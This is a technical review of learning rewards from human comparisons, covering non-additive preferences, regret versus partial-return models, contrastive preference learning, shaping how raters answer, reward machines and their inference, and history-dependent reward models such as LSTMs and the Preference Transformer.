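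People sometimes choose the clip with the lower total reward even when they can see both totals. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to train a simulated robot arm to open a window. The volunteers compared pairs of clips, with each clip's total reward displayed as a guide for close cases. In comparisons like one the researchers illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

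The researchers don't report how often this happened. The rewards came from the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), whose designers had written a formula based on the positions of the hand and the window. The volunteers may have had different rewards in mind. If each jerky movement makes a clip worse for them by the same amount whatever happens at the other steps, their preferences are additive even though they contradict the displayed totals. But if a detour bothers them only because the arm later has to come back, the effect of one step depends on another. Choices between clips with different benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases. To do that, the researchers would have had to show the same detour with different continuations and see whether the volunteers' preferences changed.

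## What goes wrong when a learner wrongly assumes sums?

A learner that assumes additive rewards will always find some, even if the person's preferences are not additive. In the cup-and-coffee example, no fixed rewards for placing a cup (P) and pouring coffee (C) match the values of the four trajectories, but the learner can still look for the rewards that come closest. Call the two rewards p and c, and suppose that the learner knows all four values exactly. The method of least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors:

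(p + c − 10)² + (2p − 0)² + (p + c + 5)² + (2c + 10)²

The sum is smallest where both its derivatives are zero, which requires 6p + 2c = 5 and 2p + 6c = −15. The solution is p = 1.875 and c = −3.125.

| Trajectory | Value | Fitted total | Residual (value minus fitted total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 10 | −1.25 | 11.25 |
| PP | 0 | 3.75 | −3.75 |
| CP | −5 | −1.25 | −3.75 |
| CC | −10 | −6.25 | −3.75 |

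P has the higher reward, so the robot places a cup at both steps and earns 0 when it could have earned 10. The residuals also have a clear pattern. The fit badly underrates the one trajectory in which the two actions work together and slightly overrates the other three.

Learning from comparisons leads to the same behaviour. If the person compares every possible pair of trajectories many times, and the learner fits the standard formula to the answers, P scores about 1.28 points higher than C. The fitted formula then predicts that the person will choose PC over PP 22% of the time, but the person almost always chooses PC.

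More data of the same kind doesn't help, because extra answers average out noise and the four values had none. Whatever the data, PP has the highest total if p is greater than c, CC has the highest if c is greater, and all four trajectories tie if p and c are equal. The robot therefore never has a reason to choose PC over all the others.

Changing the mix of trajectories can even make the error harder to notice. If almost all the data shows PC, the fitted rewards approach 7.5 for P and 2.5 for C, so the learner expects two cups and no coffee (PP) to be worth 15. If the robot mostly collects data on its own behaviour, almost all the data shows PP, and the rewards approach 0 for P and −2.5 for C. The learner then predicts the value of PP almost exactly but still ranks PC below it.

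### How much harm a wrong model does

A wrong model of human choice doesn't always do this much damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they only construct such cases by choosing the model errors adversarially. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

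In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong model of a person harmed reward inference much more than the person's irrationality did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward because a larger one was out of sight. A learner that assumed the person had seen both would infer that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one.

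### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

The partial-return assumption can be a fairly harmless mistake if people actually judge clips by regret, the expected return that a clip's actions gave up. The learner can still fit their choices, but it learns estimates of optimal advantages and uses them as rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) investigated the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

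If the estimates are exact, the best policies stay the same. In any state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and an agent gets it only by taking a best action every time. In the earlier example, the robot loses a point for each step until it reaches the sink. A step toward the sink has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so the robot still does best to walk straight there.

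These rewards can speed up learning, because each one shows immediately whether a step was a mistake. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random versions of the delivery game, using advantages learned from 100,000 artificial comparisons. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when rewarded with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. But this learning is unnecessary, since the robot could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

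Problems arise when the learner's estimates are wrong. As with ordinary rewards, comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the estimates are all 1.5 too high, so that a step toward the sink earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping forward and back then earns 1 point, and the robot does best by pacing forever. If the estimates are only 0.5 too high, the same loop loses 1 point and the robot goes to the sink. Estimates that are too low can make a robot quit a task it should continue indefinitely.

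A robot that takes the highest-scoring action in each state avoids this problem, because the constant raises every action's score equally. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs, varying the task, the number of comparisons, the clip length and whether the answers were noisy. The approaches performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task ought to end. In the other two, both approaches were nearly optimal. The grids had at most ten cells, so the low rate of differences may not hold for larger tasks.

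Including clips that continue past the end of a task, where the reward is zero, again helps to fix the constant. In 30 larger grids, these clips brought the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not to 0. The robot that treated the estimates as rewards performed poorly without these clips, while the one that chose the highest-scoring action did about equally well either way. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often make every episode of a task the same length.

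Another solution is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there. In 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two approaches. Knox and colleagues don't recommend it, though, because if people judge clips by partial return, the subtraction can change which policies are best. Assuming partial return, by contrast, can work under either model, provided the end of the task has the right value.

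The result may help explain the success of language models trained on human comparisons. Their developers have usually treated each answer as a single step and trained the model to maximise the learned score for that answer, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the future, but it needs a justification if the score is a reward. The program is the same under both interpretations, so its success can't show which one is true of the people who compared the answers. The grid experiments can't show this either, because their comparisons came from the regret formula, not from people.

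### Learning the policy directly

If people's choices reveal advantages, the learner may not need rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that assumes the regret model and fits a policy to the choices.

The method relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. The best policy π* then takes better actions more often, but not always, and its probabilities satisfy

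A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where A* is the optimal advantage in this setting and α sets the size of the bonus. The learner can therefore replace each unknown advantage with the logarithm of a probability. If α = 1 and there is no discounting, the predicted choice between two clips becomes

Pr(A ≻ B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

where π(A) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip A.

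Suppose the current policy walks toward the sink with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. In one clip the robot takes two steps toward the sink, and in another it takes two steps away. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.64 for the first clip and 0.04 for the second, so the policy implies that people will choose the first clip 94% of the time. If they choose it more often, training raises the 0.8 probability of walking toward the sink. This is supervised learning, as when a program learns to label photographs, and it involves no trial and error.

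It also removes the problem of the constant, since the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited choices from people who follow the regret model, the method finds the best policy for those people's reward. With limited data, many policies can fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions that never appear in the data. The researchers reduce this risk by giving the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that make the actions in the data more likely.

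Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with camera images as input. The main comparison was with a method that learns rewards under the partial-return assumption and then trains a policy on them. When the data included comparisons between all pairs of clips, contrastive preference learning did better on four tasks and tied on a fifth. With only one comparison for every two clips, the two methods performed about equally, but the contrastive one was simpler. It took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. A program had labelled the clips by regret, so the results don't show that people judge clips that way.

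The researchers also used four sets of 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. Contrastive preference learning scored higher than the partial-return method on three sets, but on the fourth it scored 48 and the partial-return method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the choices in the fourth set did not follow regret, because a single person made them by rules planned in advance. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how much the method depends on its model of the person.

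*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) use the regret approach to train safe policies. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticizes the approach for treating every clip as if the best policy had produced it, which can lead the learner to attribute a poor policy's bad outcome to chance. It proposes recording which policy produced each clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, where this confusion doesn't arise because adding a word to a text has no random result.

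None of this helps in the coffee example. If the policy cannot depend on whether a cup is in place, it places a cup with the same probability q at each step, and the product of its action probabilities is q(1 − q) for both PC and CP. Fitting q to the person's choices (again with α = 1) gives about 0.78. The robot would then place two cups on 61% of its attempts and make a proper cup of coffee on 17%.

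### Changing how people answer

Designers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game, in which participants first learn what every coin, roadblock and sheep is worth. In each experiment, the researchers steered one group toward partial return and another toward regret, and used a third as a control.

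In the first experiment, people compared pairs of clips. The researchers kept data from 39 people who saw each clip's partial return, 43 who saw its regret and 42 who saw neither. Nobody told the people who saw these numbers to use them. This method can't be used in practice, because a designer who could calculate the numbers would already know the rewards.

The second experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge clips by it. They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and then compared 50 more pairs without help. The question on the screen also changed, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?" Each group had ten people.

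The third experiment varied only the question each group saw. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with a noise-free version of each model, first for the control group and then for the group steered toward that model.

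| Intervention | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantities and training them had clear effects for both models. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, changing the question again did not bring people's answers significantly closer to the model each question was meant for.

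Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the different game to test whether training carries over to tasks for which the designer doesn't know the rewards. Three new groups of ten were trained in partial return, trained in regret, or given the control instructions. They then learned a spaceship game with different rewards and compared clips from it. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers think the regret group was tired. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to concentrate, that group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2, and the regret group was also less confident in its calculations. Another possible reason is that the control group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

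The percentages make these results look more certain than they are, because the groups were small. The statistical tests treated hundreds of answers as independent, although they came from nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

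Answers that fit the model better usually led to better driving. But a learner that assumed partial return often failed to find a good policy even when it used answers from people trained in partial return. Most of the clips stopped before the game ended, so the answers left the constant undetermined. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with clips that reached the destination early made good policies much more common. The same learner did well with answers from people trained in regret, perhaps because it was learning advantages and using them as rewards.

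### Better measurement or a different preference?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That description is fair for the delivery game, where the researchers told participants what to want. Someone who knows the value of each coin but adds badly will answer more accurately after learning to add. When people haven't been told what to want, nobody can check whether training has made their answers more accurate or only more uniform.

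Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3, which suggests that people trained in partial return were following a rule they often thought was wrong. Their training had explicitly told them not to base their choice of path on whether the van looked likely to score more later.

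In the coffee example, this kind of training would mean teaching the person to give 1.875 points for each cup placed and −3.125 for each pour, and to prefer the higher total. Their answers would then fit the additive model perfectly, but they would rank two empty cups above a cup of coffee. A better fit indicates better measurement only if the model correctly describes what the person cares about.

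One objection is that people often have no finished preference for training to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of evidence that people construct many preferences on the spot and that some answers reflect no preference. In their analysis of ratings of AI behaviour, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. On this view, asking "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because each rater has to decide what the question means.

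But this doesn't make every way of shaping the answers equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether answers stay the same over time and under different wordings, and whether they predict what people choose. Well-trained raters could easily pass the check for consistency over time, because a memorised rule gives the same answer every week. Predicting their choices is a harder test. After training, the raters could watch the robot that learned from their answers and the one that learned from the control group's, and say which they would rather have.

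How much training is acceptable also depends on what the answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the designer's own judgement, teaching them the designer's rule is part of the job. If their answers are evidence about some fact, such as which route is faster, training is good when it makes them more accurate. But if they have the authority to decide how the system should behave, training them to ignore the future takes part of that decision away from them.

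## Can adding memory to the state restore the sum?

The cup-and-coffee values became a sum of rewards once the state included one extra fact, whether a cup was already in place, and the reward for pouring could depend on it. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have looked for general ways to describe what information the state must include about the past, to add it, and sometimes to learn it from data.

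### From histories to larger states

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies decision processes that are Markovian except for their rewards. The designer uses temporal logic to describe the behaviour to be rewarded, such as "the coffee has arrived, and someone ordered it within the last five steps". An algorithm then converts the process into an ordinary Markov decision process with more states.

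*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. In a household version, a robot is either in the kitchen or outside it, and earns a reward only the first time it enters. The larger process has four states instead of two, because each state records both the robot's location and whether it had been in the kitchen before. The robot earns the reward only in the state where it is in the kitchen for the first time.

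The larger process is equivalent to the original if each new state corresponds to one old state, offers the same actions with the same transition probabilities, and has the reward that the original process would give for the history that led there. Any policy for the larger process then translates into a history-dependent policy for the original with the same expected return. This lets the designer solve the larger problem with standard methods and translate the answer back.

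This restores the sum for the learning algorithm, but the person's preferences are still non-additive over the robot's actions alone.

### A reward machine for the coffee

A reward machine is a compact way to write such a summary. In *Reward Machines*, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues define its simple form by these parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀ and possibly some states that end the task
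- a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the latest step that the agent can detect
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the machine state and the propositions that are now true and gives the next machine state
- an output function δᵣ, which takes the same inputs and gives a reward

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by listing the propositions that are true after each step. In the general form, each machine state outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force the robot used.

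The coffee example needs two machine states, "no cup" and "cup", and two propositions, P (the robot has just placed a cup) and C (it has just poured coffee). The machine starts in "no cup".

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup | P | 0 | Cup |
| No cup | C | −5 | No cup |
| Cup | P | 0 | Cup |
| Cup | C | 10 | Cup |

The four trajectories then run as follows:

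| Trajectory | Machine states | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | No cup → cup → cup | 0, 10 | 10 |
| PP | No cup → cup → cup | 0, 0 | 0 |
| CP | No cup → no cup → cup | −5, 0 | −5 |
| CC | No cup → no cup → no cup | −5, −5 | −10 |

The returns match the person's values, but the machine also assigns returns to longer trajectories that the person never judged. Placing a cup and pouring twice gives a return of 20, although the second pour would probably overflow the cup. A designer who wants to account for overflow needs a third machine state for a full cup.

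### Learning with a machine

In the product construction, the agent learns from these rewards by treating the environment state s and the machine state u as one combined state (s, u). When an action a takes the environment to s′, the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward. If the robot's arm has 100 possible positions, pairing them with the coffee machine's two states gives 200 combined states. The reward is Markovian in the combined state, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

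An agent that knows the machine's rules can also learn more from each action. Suppose the robot pours coffee onto the bare table and earns −5. Under the rules, the same movement would have earned 10 if the machine had been in the "cup" state. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), therefore adds one experience for every machine state after each real action, so the robot learns about both cases from a single pour. CRM still finds the best policy in the limit when the task is finite and the values are stored in a table.

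Their hierarchical method, HRM, learns a separate skill for each transition between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. It often learns faster at first, but it can end up with a worse policy because each skill is trained only to reach the next machine state quickly, regardless of what comes afterwards.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Over 20 training runs, CRM averaged nine laps by the end and HRM about six. The robot trained with HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the one trained with CRM slowed down in time to turn.

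A standard algorithm that received the combined state but made no other use of the machine did no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. So a larger state can make the reward Markovian without making the task learnable in practice. CRM was not always the best choice. When the robot had to run to a distant point past a series of checkpoints, HRM got there in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 in some runs.

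### Inferring the machine from rewards

If nobody has written the machine, the agent can try to infer it from experience. Several methods build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton from a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence (or, for a reward machine, what rewards the sequence produces). In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the guess gets wrong.

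In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020), an agent can work out what the machine has to remember by trying different sequences of actions in the environment and observing the rewards. In the paper's example, an agent that finds a treasure map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 for the four steps. If it goes from the map to the jeweller and only then to the treasure, it earns 10, 0 and 0.

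Trying a particular sequence can be difficult, though. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* that to answer a query about the sequence red, blue, red, the agent has to find actions that produce those events in that order. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) let the agent give up after a set number of attempts and record the answer as "no reward". This worked well in a task where the agent chose among several levers and had no environment state to navigate.

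L* made little progress when a robot on a 5 × 5 grid earned a reward for picking fruit only after cleaning up every stain. A state-merging method did better. It arranges all recorded sequences in a tree, then repeatedly combines branches that the records give no reason to keep apart. Paired with a suitable learning algorithm, it found a good policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for a learner that had the correct automaton from the start. On another task in the same grid, L* did better than state merging.

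Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid membership queries. Their agent acts on its current guess about the machine until it receives rewards that contradict the guess. It then stores that episode and looks for the smallest machine consistent with all the stored episodes, trying one state, then two, and so on. Deciding whether a consistent machine of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and they use a logic solver. In a driving task that required stopping at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads, the agent learned the best policy within 100,000 steps. Two other methods earned almost nothing even after as many as two million steps.

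These methods use the reward at every step, which a person comparing whole trajectories doesn't provide. In the coffee example, suppose the machine records whether the robot has poured coffee, instead of whether it has placed a cup. Before the first pour, placing a cup (P) earns 0 and pouring coffee (C) earns 10. Afterwards, P earns −15 and C earns −20. The returns for PC, PP, CP and CC are again 10, 0, −5 and −10. Both machines have two states, so choosing the smallest doesn't determine which is right. The reward for an initial pour would distinguish them, since it is −5 under the original machine and 10 under the alternative. A learner that sees only comparisons of whole trajectories needs longer ones to tell the machines apart. For example, placing a cup and then pouring twice returns 20 under the original machine and −10 under the alternative.

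### Inferring the machine from comparisons

REMAP, an algorithm from Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replaces the membership queries of L* with comparisons. It works as follows:

1. The learner sets up a table. Each row is the beginning of a sequence, each column is a continuation, and each cell stands for the machine's output at the end of the combined sequence. Comparisons give no numbers, so every cell starts as an unknown.
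2. The teacher compares sequences until the learner can sort them all. Cells that tie receive the same unknown.
3. The learner checks whether the rows can serve as machine states. If one more event leads to a row unlike any existing state, that row becomes a new state. If two rows look the same but the same event has different results after them, the learner adds a column that separates them.
4. Once the table passes these checks, a constraint solver chooses numbers for the unknowns that respect the teacher's ordering.
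5. The teacher checks the resulting machine. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample and the correct output for it. The learner adds this sequence and its beginnings to the table and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the teacher uses the original coffee machine, the learner is given the possible outputs −5, 0 and 10, and doing nothing counts as 0. The teacher's comparisons show that doing nothing ties with P and that both beat C. The learner's first machine therefore tracks only whether the last action was a pour, and the solver might choose an output of −5 after a pour and 0 otherwise. The teacher replies that PC should end with 10. This shows that doing nothing and P, which had looked the same, differ in what a pour gives next: −5 after doing nothing and 10 after P. The learner adds a column for a further pour, and its next machine is correct. This machine has four states because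 REMAP attaches outputs to states instead of transitions, but it converts into the two-state reward machine.

If the teacher is consistent and checks each guess perfectly, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. For a machine with n states and k possible outputs, it needs at most n + k − 1 checks, or six in the coffee example. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks, such as delivering mail and coffee or collecting materials to build a tool. For a table with N different sequences, it used about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons. By this formula, 1,000 sequences take about 1,450 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 membership queries.

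The teacher can also check a guess on random sequences. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong on no more than 5% of sequences, the teacher has to test 74 sequences at the first check and increase that number by about 14 at each later check.

REMAP's teacher compares the final outputs of two sequences rather than their returns, so its comparisons differ somewhat from those people make about clips. PP and CP both end with a reward of 0, so the teacher calls them equal, while the person in the coffee example prefers PP because nothing has spilled. To compare whole trajectories, the machine would have to output the running total. A finite machine can't do that for trajectories of unlimited length, because the coffee totals can grow without limit.

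### When an automaton makes the comparisons

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF* (reinforcement learning from automaton feedback), start with a known automaton and use it to compare trajectories. One version gives each trajectory a score:

score = wₛ × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

For example, with weights of 10 per completed subgoal and 1 per square of remaining distance, a trajectory that completes two subgoals and ends three squares from the next one has a score of 20 − 3 = 17. The learner receives only comparisons showing which of two trajectories has the higher score. It fits a reward for each action in each combined state so that the preferred trajectory has the larger discounted sum of rewards. The rewards are Markovian in the combined state, and the automaton supplies the memory.

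The method learned effective policies in simulated tasks such as fetching a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon, and it often did better than reward machines with hand-picked rewards. Alinejad and colleagues also prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy under certain assumptions, including that the learned returns are close to the true ones for most trajectories. This is a strong assumption, because comparisons without noise don't show how far apart two returns are.

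Alinejad and colleagues use no human comparisons, which they present as an advantage. But a designer still has to provide the automaton, so the method does not reveal what a person's preferences depend on.

### Limits of finite machines

Reward machines can count only up to a fixed number. If a robot has to lay out as many saucers as cups, and there are never more than ten cups, a reward machine can use a separate state for each count.

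The designer also has to choose the propositions. If these record only placing and pouring, no machine built on them can reflect a preference for hot coffee. Gaon and Brafman avoid this choice by having the automaton read the environment's states directly. In the fruit-picking task, however, L* then produced a large automaton that fitted one particular map. Neural networks can learn their own summary of the past, though the summary is usually harder to interpret.

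Even well-chosen propositions help only if the agent detects them correctly. If a camera misses the cup, the reward machine stays in "no cup" and gives a reward of −5 instead of 10 for a good pour. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect detectors and acknowledged that this is often unrealistic. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) is a later attempt to handle such errors.

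The number of machine states can also grow quickly. If a robot has to collect ten objects in any order, the machine needs a different state for each of the 1,024 sets of objects the robot could have collected. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) reduces this problem by adding variables to the state, in this case one per object, instead of listing every combination. The planner can then ignore a variable where it makes no difference. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need to remember when a customer placed an order if a storm makes every delivery too risky.

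### Could people be the teachers?

None of these studies recovered a reward machine from real people's comparisons. REMAP's teacher was a program with access to the correct machine, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic preferences to future work.

Wrong answers may be a bigger obstacle than the number of comparisons. Raters in the 2017 experiments with deep neural networks took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace 1,460 comparisons would take about one to two hours. But a 5% error rate would produce about 73 wrong answers. REMAP treats every answer as correct, so a single mistaken tie can merge two outputs that should be different, and contradictory answers can leave the solver with no solution.

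The checks would be even harder for a person. Someone who can easily say which of two clips is better would have to examine a proposed machine, find a sequence it gets wrong, and give the correct number for that sequence. Testing random sequences removes the need to search for a mistake, but the person would still have to judge whether the machine's number for each sequence was right. One of the main reasons for asking people for comparisons is that they find it hard to give such numbers.

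## Do reward models that see the history predict people better?

Someone has to choose a reward machine's propositions and check its rules. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of the past from judgements of whole trajectories. If people's preferences depend on history, a reward model with such a summary should predict their choices better than a Markovian one, and agents trained on it should behave more as people want. Several research groups have compared the two kinds of model, with mixed results.

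### One label for a bag of steps

In multiple-instance learning, the training examples come in groups called bags, and only the whole bag has a label. Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag of steps whose label is its return, and the learner has to work out the reward for each step. They write the return as

G = R(s₁, a₁, h₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ, hₙ), where hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after step t. It starts at a fixed value h₀, and the rule δ updates it at each step. A reward machine has the same structure, but here the hidden state is a list of numbers, and the network learns both δ and R from the labels.

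The update rule is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and has adjustable gates controlling how much of its memory it keeps. Early and colleagues compared three variants:

- The embedding-space LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the final hidden state. The step rewards are the differences between successive predictions.
- The instance-space LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds the rewards up, so training adjusts them directly.
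- The third variant also predicts step rewards, but it has a skip connection, which passes the current step straight to the part of the network that predicts the reward. The hidden state then only has to store the past.

The Markovian baseline also adds up step rewards, but it has no hidden state.

In the first four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and can earn rewards in a treasure zone, while the official state records only its position. The fifth is a modified version of a standard spacecraft-landing task.

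| Task | What else the reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed (the treasure costs a point per step before that and earns one afterwards) |
| Moving | Where the treasure zone is, as it slides left and right |
| Key | Whether the agent has picked up the key |
| Charger | How long the agent has spent in a charging zone |
| Lunar Lander | Whether the craft has spent 50 steps on the pad and should now take off and hover |

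On the key task, the Markovian baseline predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the three LSTMs had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The embedding-space LSTM predicted returns best on this task, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as the baseline's (0.010 and 0.011). The variant with the skip connection had a reward error of 0.001 and was best overall across the five tasks.

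Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the learned hidden state. Agents trained with the skip-connection model performed closest to agents given the true rewards and true hidden state, and outperformed them on two tasks. Agents given the true rewards but only the official state did poorly.

These experiments show that a network can recover a hidden memory when the labels depend on one, but not that people's labels depend on one. A program produced all the labels from rules that depended on history, so the Markovian baseline was bound to fail. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people would be more likely to give comparisons or rough ratings than exact returns, and that their labels would be scarcer and noisier. They tested only the effect of noise, by swapping labels between trajectories. On almost every measure, the best LSTM did better than the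 baseline with perfect labels until at least 30% of the LSTM's labels were swapped.

### Weighting the moments

The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues learns from comparisons of clips. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which combines information from different positions in a sequence through a mechanism called attention. The score of a clip with n steps is

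w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and the probability of choosing a clip is the usual logistic function of the difference in scores. Each reward rₜ depends on the clip up to step t, and each weight wₜ on the whole clip.

To calculate the weights, the network first summarises the clip up to each step as a list of numbers. From each summary it computes the reward rₜ and two further lists, a query qₜ and a key kₜ. The better the query of step i matches the key of step t, the more attention step i pays to step t. Each step divides a total of 1 among all the steps, and the weight of step t is the average share it receives:

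wₜ = (1/n) × Σᵢ [exp(qᵢ·kₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)]

Suppose that in a two-step clip, the first step gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the second, while the second gives 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to itself. Each step's weight is the average attention it receives, so the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The network learns the weights from the comparisons alone. In clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned toward the goal and when it flipped over.

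The weights can affect how easily the network learns and how it divides the score among the steps, but they don't let the model represent any new preferences, since history-dependent rewards can already add up to any score. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Verma and Metcalf (2024) use a similar formula but take the weights from a network that models how the environment changes from step to step.

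Kim and colleagues drop the weights when they train the agent, which receives only the rewards rₜ. This can change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1 and 5 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two rewards of 2. The weighted scores are 1.4 and 2, so the model predicts that people will choose the second clip 65% of the time. But the agent earns 6 points for the first clip and 4 for the second.

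### The results with human labels

Kim and colleagues compared reward models on tasks in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. The reward model assigns a reward to each recorded step, and the agent learns from these rewards using Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a standard algorithm. The researchers compared the clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task, with clips about three seconds long.

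The table shows average scores with these human labels. In the maze, hopping and walking tasks, random behaviour scores 0 and expert behaviour scores 100. The robot-arm scores are success rates. The LSTM is the skip-connection model, adapted to comparisons. The last column shows scores for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward.

| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's reward |
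|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Much of the transformer's 29-point lead over the Markovian model in AntMaze must come from something other than access to the past. The LSTM also uses the history, but it beat the Markovian model by only 4 points there and did worse than it on the robot-arm tasks. The 29-point gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people's judgements depend on history.

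Kim and colleagues also trained the models on labels from a script that chose whichever clip had the larger sum of benchmark rewards. These preferences are additive, yet the transformer averaged 50.0 in AntMaze and the Markovian model 26.3. So most of the gap appears even when the labels don't depend on history. The researchers suggest that the transformer uses past information to produce rewards that guide the agent better.

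The hopping and walking tasks fit the hypothesis more closely. The transformer led by 21 points with human labels and by only half a point with scripted ones, as we would expect if the human labels depended on the history and the scripted ones did not. But most of the lead with human labels came from a single hopping task, on which the Markovian model averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 30 across runs.

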